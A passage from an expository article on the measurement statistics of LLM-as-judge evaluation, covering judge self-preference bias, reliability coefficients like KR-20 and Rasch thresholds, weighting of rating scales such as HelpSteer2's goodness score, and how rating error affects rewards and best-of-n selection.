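Here θ is the response's quality as the judge scores it, which is the same for all four versions of the prompt. As in Yazdani and colleagues' method for rubrics, α is discrimination and β is difficulty, but each version has its own α, and its own β for each score. If β for a score of 4 is 0.5 with the original prompt and 0.8 with the typing errors, a response with a quality of 0.65 will probably get at least a 4 with the original prompt and less than a 4 with the typing errors.

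The researchers then calculate two figures. One measures how much the variance in quality among responses with the same score changes between versions, and they accept values up to 0.10. The other is marginal reliability:

ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty of the estimates)

They treat a ρ of 0.7 as the minimum. On HelpSteer2's attributes, GPT-4o met both requirements for helpfulness and verbosity, and Gemini 2.5 Flash met both for helpfulness and correctness. But on complexity, Gemini's figure for consistency between versions was 1.08, more than ten times the limit. No judge reached a ρ of 0.7 for coherence; values ranged from 0.40 to 0.68.

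More detailed instructions often reduced the variation in ratings between versions. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue sounded, this variation fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when it also reasoned before scoring. For GPT-4o mini, however, reasoning first raised the variation from 0.21 to 0.47.

These edits are mild. Choi and colleagues regard a fully rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. This view is reasonable if the developer will never change the prompt, but two teams that write their own prompts for "helpfulness" can't assume their scores are comparable.

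### Judges that score their own responses

Self-bias is a judge's tendency to score its own responses higher than equally good responses from other models. It is hard to measure, because a strong model may give its own responses high scores simply because they are good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to separate the two. In simplified form, their regression is:

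judge's score = baseline + β × human score + γ × own

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 if it didn't, so γ is how much higher the judge scores its own responses than others with the same human score. The full version also accounts for the judge's general leniency and for favouring models from its own family.

Nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged all 5,364 responses on six qualities. Three trained people rated each response on the same scales. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The biases were small, but so were the differences between models, since most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-bias.

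The human scores are not a very reliable reference, though. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, averaged only 0.28, ranging from 0.14 for logical robustness to 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness. All three raters still gave the same score 81% of the time, because most responses got the same high score, which made chance agreement common. Some levels were also poorly defined. The middle level for logical robustness meant that the rater couldn't tell whether the reasoning was correct, not that its quality was middling.

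Noise in the human scores can make a fair judge look biased toward its own responses. If we treat 0.28 as the reliability of one rater, the mean of three has a reliability of about 0.54. Suppose a judge scores all responses fairly, and its own really are 0.04 better than the others. The regression would attribute only about 54% of that advantage to quality, leaving an apparent self-bias of about 0.02. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise could inflate their estimates. They got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from a separate family of judges. This is reassuring, although those scores contain errors too.

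Hard questions can also create apparent self-bias. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, and may vote for its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's poor response with an equally poor one from another model. On one set of open-ended prompts, Qwen2.5-14B gave its own worse responses an average vote of 24.9%, only 9.2 percentage points more than it gave the replacements. When the researchers applied the control to four earlier studies, only about half the findings remained statistically significant. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also found that much of stronger models' self-preference was justified by better answers.

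Judges can favor their own outputs even when they score with a rubric. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared judges' yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion with the results of programs that checked it. On coding problems, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, but its false acceptance rate was 20 times as high for its own code as for code from unrelated models. On simple instructions such as "no commas", the bias was statistically significant for only two of the 12 judges. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. On HealthBench, where no program can check the criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

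### Giving the same wrong score every time

Many developers check a judge by running it twice, but this only measures how repeatable its scores are. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), a judge gave 20 responses identical scores on both runs, for a perfect coefficient of 1.000. Zhu points out that the result would have been the same however good or bad the judge was. A judge could, for example, give a false answer full marks both times.

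In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a judge that always gives the same verdict to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They tested whether seven judges could tell when a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the claim's format, word order or formality, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim too strong, for example by deleting "may" from "may improve performance". Three people checked each edit to see whether it changed what the sentence claimed.

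The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, so they would have looked excellent in a test that used only harmless edits. They changed their verdict after 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as turning "some" into "all", and after 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. An unchanged verdict doesn't necessarily mean the judge missed the edit, since its score may have dropped slightly without crossing the line between two verdicts.

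Choi and colleagues found a similar gap between reliability and agreement with people on image tasks. Their judges had marginal reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96 on these tasks, the highest in the study, but the judges' scores had close to zero correlation with human scores. The judges were apparently measuring something quite precisely, but it was different from what the people were rating.

### Why a perfect scorer also gets 0.52

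A common way to estimate reliability without gold labels is to check whether the items on a test agree with one another. For yes-or-no items, the usual statistic is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20. Zhu tested whether KR-20 measures the reliability of the judge.

The test used 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements. Zhu assembled the answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on every element was known in advance. Zhu often replaced a missing element with a similar sentence that made a different claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each element was present and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers.

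The judge got 85 of these 1,800 verdicts wrong (4.72%). In nearly all of these errors, it accepted an element that was absent from the answer. It accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of those present, which added about half an element to the average answer's score. In one case it credited an answer about refrigerators with describing the expansion valve, although the answer never mentioned a valve.

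KR-20 compares the spread of the total scores with the spread expected if the elements were unrelated:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the totals)

K is the number of elements, and p is the share of answers that contain a given element. If the elements are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of p(1 − p), and KR-20 is 0. If some answers are better overall, they tend to contain more elements than the others, which spreads out the totals and raises KR-20.

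The correct verdicts alone are enough to calculate KR-20. The average answer contains 5.51 of the ten elements, so p is about 0.55 and the sum of p(1 − p) is about 2.47. The totals have a standard deviation of 2.16, or a variance of 4.67. KR-20 is therefore 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about 0.52. Zhu's exact values were 0.5231 for the correct verdicts and 0.5223 for the judge's.

The value of 0.52 describes the set of answers, not the judge's reliability. If the answers had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 1.8, even perfect scoring would give only 0.26. Statisticians call this restriction of range. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% could get values from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied. A judge with twice the error rate of another could get almost the same value if the answers it scored were more varied.

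The near-identical values were partly a coincidence. If the judge's errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. But they were concentrated in certain answers and questions, which made the elements seem more closely related and raised KR-20 again. Concentrated errors can therefore make a judge look more reliable.

Two other statistics that resemble accuracy, the dependability index and the Livingston–Lewis estimate, had similar problems. With a pass mark of five elements, 92.8% of the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were correct. For a scorer that never makes a mistake, the dependability index was 0.54 and the Livingston–Lewis estimate of accuracy was 0.78. The Livingston–Lewis figure is low because the method treats the ten elements as a sample from a longer list and counts chance variation in which elements were sampled as error.

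The study used only one judge, and the judge's task was easier than most because the answers repeat the checklist's sentences word for word. Its error rate is therefore a poor estimate of other judges' error rates, but the point about KR-20 doesn't depend on that rate.

### The 0.7 threshold

Zhu's criticism also applies to the threshold of 0.7 that Choi and colleagues use. Choi and colleagues write that a judge with low marginal reliability "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". But ρ, like any reliability, falls when the responses are more alike, so a judge that just reaches 0.7 on a varied batch can fall below it on a more uniform batch, even if it scores both equally precisely. This may explain why all seven judges failed on coherence in HelpSteer2, where almost every response is coherent.

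The scale affects ρ too. When GPT-4o rated how natural dialogues sounded, its ρ was 0.57 on a three-level scale, well below the threshold, and 0.95 on a five-level scale. The model was the same, so the low value can't have shown a fundamental lack of capability. A low ρ is a good reason to look for a problem, which may be in the judge, the scale or the choice of responses.

### What to report about a judge's scale

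Zhu and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* both recommend what to disclose about a judge. Together with the other studies, they suggest that a report should state:

- The objective, the full wording of the levels or criteria, the numerical range, and whether the judge can give fractions.
- The exact model and prompt, and how much the scores change when someone rewords the prompt. Repeated runs of one prompt don't show this.
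- False acceptance and false rejection against gold labels, overall and for each criterion. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a team would know which lines to rewrite first.
- The spread of the responses, next to any reliability coefficient, and the value of the same coefficient for the gold labels.
- Separate results for each kind of task, since a pooled figure can hide a task on which judges barely agree.
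- Whether the judge, or another model from its family, wrote any of the responses.
- Whether the scores are raw or corrected, the size of the calibration set, whether several models share it, and which sources of chance the confidence intervals cover.
- How many of the judge's outputs were unusable and how the team counted them. With a pass mark of five, the accuracy of Zhu's judge drops from 92.8% to 79.5% if unusable outputs count as errors.

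A team without gold labels can still measure how much prompt wording affects a judge's scores by having the judge score the same responses under several paraphrases of its instructions. Zhu simulated this with three paraphrases and a judge that always gives the same score to the same prompt. The reliability estimates were accurate on average, but those from individual studies mostly ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. Three paraphrases are therefore too few for a precise estimate, and even a precise estimate would show only how consistent the judge is, not whether its scores are right.

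## When scores from different scales may be added

A weighted sum of scores from different scales could rank the worse response first even if every rater and automated judge applied each scale perfectly. The sum relies on three assumptions that careful scoring can't guarantee: the steps within each scale are equal in value, each weight suits the range its scale covers, and the value of a point on one scale doesn't depend on the scores on the others.

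### Changing the number behind a label

Game's two habitats swapped places when the code for "Good" went from 3.5 to 3, although no expert had changed a verdict. The same thing can happen with two responses that a developer scores from 1 to 5 on three equally weighted scales:

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

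Response B's total is one point higher than A's. But a 4 may be only slightly better than a 3, in which case 3.4 would be a fairer number for it. B's total would then be 8.8, which is lower than A's.

If one response scores at least as high as another on every scale, and higher on at least one, it has the higher total under any recoding that keeps the levels in order. Recoding can change which total is higher when each response scores better on some scale, which is common when a developer has to choose between good responses.

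Averages have the same weakness. If the three columns were three raters' scores for helpfulness, B would have the higher mean under one code and the lower mean under the other. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on statistics for research into how people use computers, describes nearly a century of dispute over whether to treat ordinal data as if it had equal steps. It agrees with the critics that averaging ordinal scores doesn't produce an interval scale. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) raises the same doubt about rubric scores for language models, and estimates each item's most probable level instead of the mean.

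Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argues that whether an attribute has the structure that measurement requires is an empirical question, and that anyone who claims to measure the attribute ought to test it. In one university's psychology library, Michell found 44 books that defined measurement, and 39 of them defined it roughly as assigning numbers to things according to a rule. By that definition, rating helpfulness on a five-level form counts as measuring it, even if nobody has tested whether helpfulness has the required structure.

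Some automated judges' scores give a more direct reason to doubt that the points on a scale are evenly spaced. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B scored texts from 1 to 9 and gave most texts in one dataset either a 1 or an 8. If a judge hardly ever uses 7 or 9, we have little reason to think its 8 lies halfway between them.

### What each level is worth

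Decision analysts deal with unequal steps by giving each level a value before they apply any weights. In *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2021) use the example of a new doctor with job offers in five cities. She gives San Francisco, her favourite, a value of 100 and Ann Arbor, her least favourite, 0, then puts Boston at 60, Los Angeles at 40 and Chicago at 15. The gaps are meaningful as well as the order, so moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is a much bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points). If she had only ranked the cities from 1 to 5, the two moves would have looked equal.

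Smith and Dyer call a value function measurable if it represents the order of the options and also the sizes of improvements in this way. A developer could build one for a rating scale. Suppose they decide that levels 1 to 5 are worth 0, 20, 60, 75 and 100, because 3 is the lowest level at which a user can do much with the response. With these values on all three scales, response A averages 60 and response B averages 56.7. Evenly spaced values would give A 50 and B 58.3.

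Some economists and decision theorists distrust questions about the size of an improvement, because no choice a person makes reveals the answer. Smith and Dyer cite the economist Mark Machina, who would respond to such a question by asking what it meant. They also describe a more concrete method, in which people price each improvement. If the doctor is indifferent between a salary of $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, being in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor is worth $20,000 a year to her.

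A developer could measure the value of each step on a scale in reading time. If the developer would accept two extra minutes of reading to raise a response from 2 to 3, but only half a minute to raise it from 3 to 4, the first step is worth four times as much as the second. This assumes that a minute is worth the same to a reader with plenty of time as to one with hardly any. Measuring the steps in dollars similarly assumes that a dollar is worth the same to people with high and low salaries.

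### The range behind a weight

Once each level has a value between 0 for the worst and 1 for the best, the weighted sum is:

V = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here v₁(x₁) is the value of the response's level on the first scale, and the weights λ add up to 1. Since each v runs from 0 to 1, λ₁ is how much the total score rises when a response moves from the worst level of the first scale to the best, so it depends on what those two levels are. Suppose one team's correctness scale runs from "false throughout" to "no errors" and another's runs from "one small error" to "no errors". The second team should give correctness much less weight, even if both teams care equally about it.

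People tend to overlook an attribute's range when they weight it. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on ways of asking for weights. When people simply stated how important each attribute was, their weights did not respond to its range. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires under both methods it tested. A developer who gives correctness a weight of 0.5 because "accuracy matters most" is likely to make the same mistake.

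*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a trade-off as how much one objective must gain to compensate for a loss on another. To estimate this, a developer can imagine a response at the bottom of every scale, choose the scale they would most like to raise to the top, and then judge how much raising each of the others to the top would be worth in comparison.

Software can also change the range without anyone deciding to, because some programs rescale each set of scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If every response in a batch has a correctness score of 3 or 4, the step between them counts as the whole scale, and small errors get four times the weight that the developer intended. Using fixed endpoints instead of each batch's lowest and highest scores avoids the problem.

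The spread of the scores matters too. To train models on HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues combined three of its attributes into a "goodness" score:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The weight on correctness is 1.8 times the weight on coherence, but correctness has about 3.5 times the influence on the total because its scores vary more. Correctness scores have a standard deviation of 1.27, against 0.65 for coherence, so a difference of one standard deviation changes the total by 1.02 for correctness and by 0.29 for coherence. This may be reasonable, since nearly all the responses are coherent, but readers can't see it from the weights alone.

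### When one score changes the worth of another

Smith and Dyer describe two kinds of independence. One, preferential independence, means that the rate at which someone would trade two attributes doesn't depend on the others. With three or more attributes, an additive value function exists only if this holds for every group of them. This condition can easily fail for model responses. For example, a developer may gladly give up some brevity for more detail when an answer is correct, but prefer a shorter answer when it is wrong. Any sum of brevity, detail and correctness will then misrank some responses, whatever values and weights the developer chooses.

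Difference independence means that an improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer give an example in which preferential independence holds and difference independence doesn't. With spending held constant, the value of a life to one person is:

value = health × √years

Health runs from 0.2 to 1 and years from 0 to 50. A given gain in health is worth more to this person if they have longer to enjoy it. An analyst who asks about health and years separately, and adds the answers with equal weights, would give perfect health for zero years half the maximum value.

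A sum can still rank these lives correctly if the analyst uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, but it is hard to ask people the right question. Someone asked which level of health is halfway between 0.2 and 1 will naturally say 0.6. For an additive function, the midpoint is the level at which the person would give up the same number of years for each half of the improvement. Starting from 50 years, this person would give up 40 to go from 0.2 to about 0.45, and the same number to go from 0.45 to 1 instead, so the midpoint is about 0.45. Smith and Dyer say that almost no one asks the question this way because it is so hard to answer.

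They recommend checking both conditions before adding scores. A developer rating responses could ask whether raising clarity from 3 to 4 is worth as much when correctness is 1 as when it is 5. Often it isn't, since a clear explanation of a wrong dose may do more harm than a muddled one. The sum would still give the same credit for clarity, letting it compensate for the wrong dose. Game suggests sometimes multiplying scores instead, so that one weights another.

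### The many-facet Rasch model

Statisticians have a different remedy for unequal steps, which works from the ratings themselves. The many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of each response along with the habits of the raters and the difficulty of the questions. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it like this:

log(probability of level k / probability of level k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

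The left-hand side is the log-odds that a rater picks a level over the one just below it. Each term on the right has a plain meaning:

- θ is the quality of the response, or whatever other attribute the raters are judging.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. A high score for "flawless" is harder to get than one for "readable".
- α is the severity of the rater, which lowers the odds of a higher level on everything they rate.
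- τₖ is the threshold for level k, which is how much harder it is to reach that level from the one below.

If θ is 2, δ and α are 0.5 each and τₖ is 0, the log-odds are 1, and the rater is about 2.7 times as likely to pick level k as level k − 1. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, so going from a 4 to a 5 can be much harder than going from a 3 to a 4. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same statistical model for leaderboards, partly so that a lenient judge can't lift one LLM above another.

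A developer could replace raw scores with estimates of θ, which have equal steps in the sense that an increase of 1 in θ always raises the log-odds by 1. However, equal steps in log-odds need not be equal in value. The model puts two responses far apart when raters consistently score one above the other. Suppose raters nearly always notice spelling mistakes but often miss a wrong dose. The gap in θ between a well-spelled response and a misspelled one could then be larger than the gap between a right dose and a wrong one, even though the dose matters more to the patient.

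The Rasch model estimates where raters place a response, and a value function specifies how much that position is worth to the developer. The developer can use both by estimating θ first and then assigning values to it.

### Levels out of order

The thresholds can also show whether raters use the levels as intended. Suppose a scale has levels 0, 1 and 2, and a response's quality, after allowing for difficulty and severity, is exactly 0. With thresholds of −1 and 1, the model gives the middle level a probability of 58% and each outer level 21%. With thresholds of 1 and −1 instead, the middle level falls to 16% and each outer level rises to 42%. When the thresholds are in this reversed order, which statisticians call disordered, the middle level is not the most likely one for any response.

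In an August 2026 study, Sachdeva and Boudol checked the order of the thresholds for nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models rated 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hate speech, nine with five levels and one with three. The thresholds were in order for questions such as whether a comment was respectful. The questions on insults and status each had one reversed step, and those on dehumanising language, violence and genocide had no overall order.

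The models still agreed well on some of these questions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 for violence. A team that checked only agreement would have missed the problem, because raters can agree closely while using a five-level scale as if it had two or three levels.

Thresholds can be disordered because raters misunderstood the words, or because few comments belong at a middle level, as may be the case with genocide. The people who built the questionnaire had already found disorder in human ratings of the genocide question and reduced it to two levels, so the problem isn't specific to language models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest merging the levels involved. Their study covers comments written by people, almost all in English, so thresholds for the helpfulness of model responses could be quite different.

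Some statistical models cannot reveal this kind of disorder. Choi and colleagues define a threshold as the quality at which a judge becomes likely to give level k or higher, so their thresholds are always in order. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) applied the Rasch formula to 17 language models' ratings of summaries, but their fitting procedure forces the thresholds into ascending order. A developer who wants to check the levels has to use a model that allows the thresholds to fall out of order.

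### When even steps are close enough

Treating ordinal scores as interval can be a sensible approximation. With the earlier values of 0, 20, 60, 75 and 100, even spacing overrates a 2 by 5 points, underrates a 3 by 10, and gets the other levels right. If the weights add up to 1, the gap between two responses' weighted averages can therefore be wrong by at most 15 points. A response that leads by more than that would also lead with the correct values, so a developer needs only a rough estimate of how uneven the steps are to know which comparisons are safe.

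Estimating uneven steps from data can also work less well than assuming even ones. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000, then tried several ways of adjusting their scores to match human ones. Using 100 human-scored essays, shifting and stretching the scores evenly cut the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 154. A more flexible method, which let the steps vary along the scale, cut it only to 178 because it fitted the quirks of those 100 essays. A larger sample might have favoured the flexible method.

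Rankings also often change little with the choice of statistical model. Katoch and colleagues warn that treating ordinal scores as interval can reverse estimated effects, and that collecting more data won't fix this. But when they compared their corrected ranking of language models with a naive one, Kendall's tau was 0.80, which means the two rankings put about 90% of the pairs of models in the same order. The correction also dealt with judges' preferences for longer responses and for models from their own family, so the remaining 10% can't all be attributed to uneven steps in the scale. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, the scale built from language models' ratings ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916, after they merged some levels to match the human scale.

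The approximation is riskier when a training method compares several responses to one prompt, because their totals may be close. It can also fail at the ends of a scale. Sunkavalli found that, relative to human raters, language models were harsher toward strong essays than toward weak ones on two of four sets of English essays, so an extra point from a human corresponded to less than an extra point from the models. On a third set the pattern reversed, so a developer can't assume one correction will suit every task.

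### Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2

Even when scales have equal steps and sensible ranges, adding their scores can count the same quality twice. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, up from 0.853 in HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy now matters more to helpfulness because nearly all responses are coherent.

Rating error limits how high such a correlation should be. If the errors on two scales are independent, the highest correlation one would expect is:

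ceiling = √(reliability of the first scale × reliability of the second)

The final kappas for helpfulness and correctness were 0.791 and 0.793. If we treat these as the reliability of one rater, and the published scores as means of three ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.92 for each scale, so the ceiling on the correlation between them is also about 0.92. The observed correlation is above this ceiling.

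This is probably because the errors are not independent. The same people scored both attributes, so someone who missed a mistake or was in a generous mood would probably raise both scores. The effect may have been larger in HelpSteer, where one person scored each response. If those scores were about as reliable as the first ratings for HelpSteer2, which had kappas of 0.465 and 0.472, the ceiling would have been only 0.47.

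Shared error can't explain the whole correlation. At a reliability of 0.92, error makes up 8% of the variance in each score, so even perfectly matched errors would add only 0.08 to the correlation. The true scores must therefore correlate at 0.94 or higher. But a true score is only the average that raters would settle on. If all of them let one overall impression determine both scores, a tendency called halo, the true scores would correlate strongly even if the two qualities were very different.

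Separate ratings would help distinguish these explanations. Sunkavalli measured the correlation between scores for different qualities of an essay, after allowing for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. It fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when six language models scored each quality in its own call instead of all of them at once. HelpSteer's developers could have had different people score helpfulness and correctness. If the correlation had stayed near the ceiling, halo within each rater would be a poor explanation.

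Two scores can be highly correlated without double counting. Larger flats usually cost more, but a buyer can care about both size and price. A better test is whether extra correctness would still be worth something if helpfulness stayed the same. If correctness matters only because it makes a response more helpful, the helpfulness score already includes it. If the developer also cares about not spreading falsehoods, correctness deserves some weight of its own.

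The goodness score gives helpfulness and correctness a combined weight of 1.45 out of 1.9. A factual error that lowers both by a point therefore lowers the total by 1.45, more than three times as much as a lost point of coherence. Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, and weights chosen this way don't necessarily reflect how much each quality is worth. Helpfulness and correctness are so similar that the split between them hardly matters. Judging by the human scores, if all 1.45 went to helpfulness, that part of the total would still have a correlation of about 0.98 with the original. The developer mainly has to decide how much weight to give the two scales together.

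## What unreliable scales do to an additive reward

An additive reward can go wrong even when the steps on each scale are equal and the weights suit the ranges, because the scores still contain rating error. The effect depends on where the error enters. Error in the labels used to train a reward model mostly increases the amount of data needed. Error in scores used directly as the reward makes comparisons between responses less reliable. Error in the scores a developer uses to choose the weights changes those weights.

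### Error in training labels

Wang and colleagues trained HelpSteer2's reward models to predict human scores, penalizing each prediction by the square of its difference from the score. The expected penalty is lowest when the model predicts the average score for responses of that kind. If half the ratings are 2 and half are 4, the best prediction is 3. Rating errors that average to zero therefore leave the expected prediction unchanged.

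These errors mean the developer needs more labels. Observed scores have 1/r times the variance of true scores, where r is the reliability, so estimating an average to the same precision takes 1/r times as many labels as it would with error-free scores. At a reliability of 0.465, about that of a single rater in HelpSteer2's first collection, this is 2.15 times as many. The multiple is higher if the model can already predict most of the real differences, because rating error then makes up most of what it can't predict.

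Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied labels that record which of two responses is better. They model training as a choice among responses whose quality follows a normal curve, and derive a limit on the average gain in quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread of quality, K is how far training may move the model from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit is the same for perfect and noisy labels. Noise lowers the gain that a developer can guarantee from a small dataset, but this effect shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Once there are many comparisons, adding more raises the limit only slowly. For example, raising pM from a thousand to a million raises it by only about 38%, assuming that K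 is large enough not to matter.

Some rating errors can't average out to zero because the scale has ends. If a response deserves the top level, any error makes its score too low. On a scale from 0 to 4, if a fifth of the ratings for such a response are 3 and the rest are 4, its average is 3.8, and collecting more ratings at the same error rate won't bring it closer to 4.

### Error in the reward itself

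When scores go straight into the reward, their errors go in too. If the errors on different scales are independent, the error in the total has this variance:

error variance of the total = w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + … + wₙ²vₙ

Here v₁ is the error variance on the first scale. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for usefulness and 0.2 for brevity, as in the first section, and the errors have standard deviations of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.1 points. Accuracy and usefulness then each contribute 0.09 to the reward's error variance, although usefulness has the smaller weight. Brevity contributes almost nothing because a program can count words with almost no error.

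For a rubric whose criteria all have the same error variance, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that the weighted average has that variance divided by an effective number of criteria:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The ibuprofen rubric's four requirements are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, so their effective number is 100/30, or about 3.3. Bhattarai and colleagues use the formula to explain why scoring separate criteria can be better than asking for one overall rating.

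Averaging criteria reduces error, but it can also shrink the real differences between outputs. If ten unrelated criteria each have a reliability of 0.5, their average has a tenth of the error variance and a tenth of the true variance of a single criterion, so its reliability is still 0.5. If the criteria's true scores instead correlate at 0.3, the reliability rises to 0.79. Splitting a rating into several criteria therefore makes the total more reliable mainly when the criteria overlap, but overlapping criteria risk counting the same quality twice.

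Decision analysts have studied the same question for people's own preferences. In *Random error in additive decompositions of multiattribute utility*, Ravinder and Kleinmuntz examined how inconsistent judgements about separate attributes carry over into the sum. In *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, Ravinder (1992) compared such sums with overall judgements in an experiment and found that splitting the problem into attributes measurably improved the quality of people's judgements. The number of attributes made no significant difference to the random error in the sum.

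### Error in the scores that set the weights

Developers often fit weights to data. For example, they might collect scores for accuracy and clarity, record whether users finished their tasks, and find the weights that best predict the outcome. Error in the scores biases these weights, and collecting a larger sample doesn't remove the bias.

Suppose accuracy and clarity really matter equally, so the outcome is one times true accuracy plus one times true clarity, and both true scores have a variance of 1. The clarity scores are exact, but the accuracy scores have a reliability of r. If ρ is the correlation between true accuracy and true clarity, a regression on a very large sample finds these weights:

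weight on accuracy = r(1 − ρ²) / (1 − rρ²)

weight on clarity = 1 + ρ(1 − r) / (1 − rρ²)

If the two qualities are unrelated and r is 0.5, accuracy gets a weight of 0.5 and clarity keeps a weight of 1. If they correlate at 0.6, accuracy's weight drops to 0.39 and clarity's rises to 1.37. Clear responses tend to be accurate, so part of the weight lost by the noisy accuracy scores shifts to clarity.

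These are the best weights for predicting the outcome from these particular scores. They are misleading if the developer reads them as the worth of each quality, or keeps using them after the accuracy scores become more reliable. A model trained with these weights gets about three and a half times as much reward for a point of clarity as for a point of accuracy, although the two are worth the same.

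### A scale's real influence on the ranking

If the observed scores on a scale have a standard deviation of s and a reliability of r, the true scores have a standard deviation of s√r. Raising a response's true score by one standard deviation adds w × s × √r to the total, so:

influence on the ranking = weight × observed spread × √reliability

The table applies the formula to HelpSteer2's goodness score, with its weights of 0.65, 0.80 and 0.45. The reliabilities come from the final kappas, adjusted for three raters as before. Some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

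| Scale | Observed spread | Reliability | Share by weight | Share after spread | Share after reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.27 | 0.92 | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| Correctness | 1.27 | 0.92 | 42% | 48% | 48% |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.69 | 24% | 14% | 12% |

Coherence has nearly a quarter of the weight but about an eighth of the influence, mostly because its spread is narrow. Reliability matters little here because averaging three filtered ratings leaves little error. If the spreads were the same but the reward used single ratings as unreliable as those in the first collection, coherence would have about 9% of the influence.

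The calculation is only an illustration, because Wang and colleagues applied the weights to scores predicted by their reward model, which have a different spread and different errors from human ratings. The shares are also calculated separately for each scale, but helpfulness and correctness are so closely correlated that they act almost as one scale with 88% of the influence.

### Picking the best of several responses

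In best-of-n selection, a model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest total. Wang and colleagues did something similar in one training run. Their model wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and they trained it to prefer the response with the highest goodness score to the one with the lowest.

Suppose both the true totals and the errors follow normal curves. The highest of n observed totals is then, on average, m standard deviations above the mean, where m is 1.03 for four responses, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Only part of that lead is real, because a response can win by being good or by getting a lucky error. On average the real part is a share r of the lead, so:

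true gain = r × m × observed spread

The observed spread is the true spread divided by √r. Substituting this gives:

true gain = √r × m × true spread = √r × error-free gain

If the true scores of ten responses have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, picking the highest-scoring one would raise the true score 1.23 points above the average with an error-free scale, but only 0.87 points with a reliability of 0.5. In the second case, the winner's observed score is 1.74 points above the average, so a developer who trusts that score would think the gain was twice its real size.

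Writing more responses can make up for the error, but the number needed climbs steeply:

| Reliability of the total | Share of the error-free gain | Responses needed to match an error-free best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 89% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 71% | about 42 |
| 0.25 | 50% | more than 500 |

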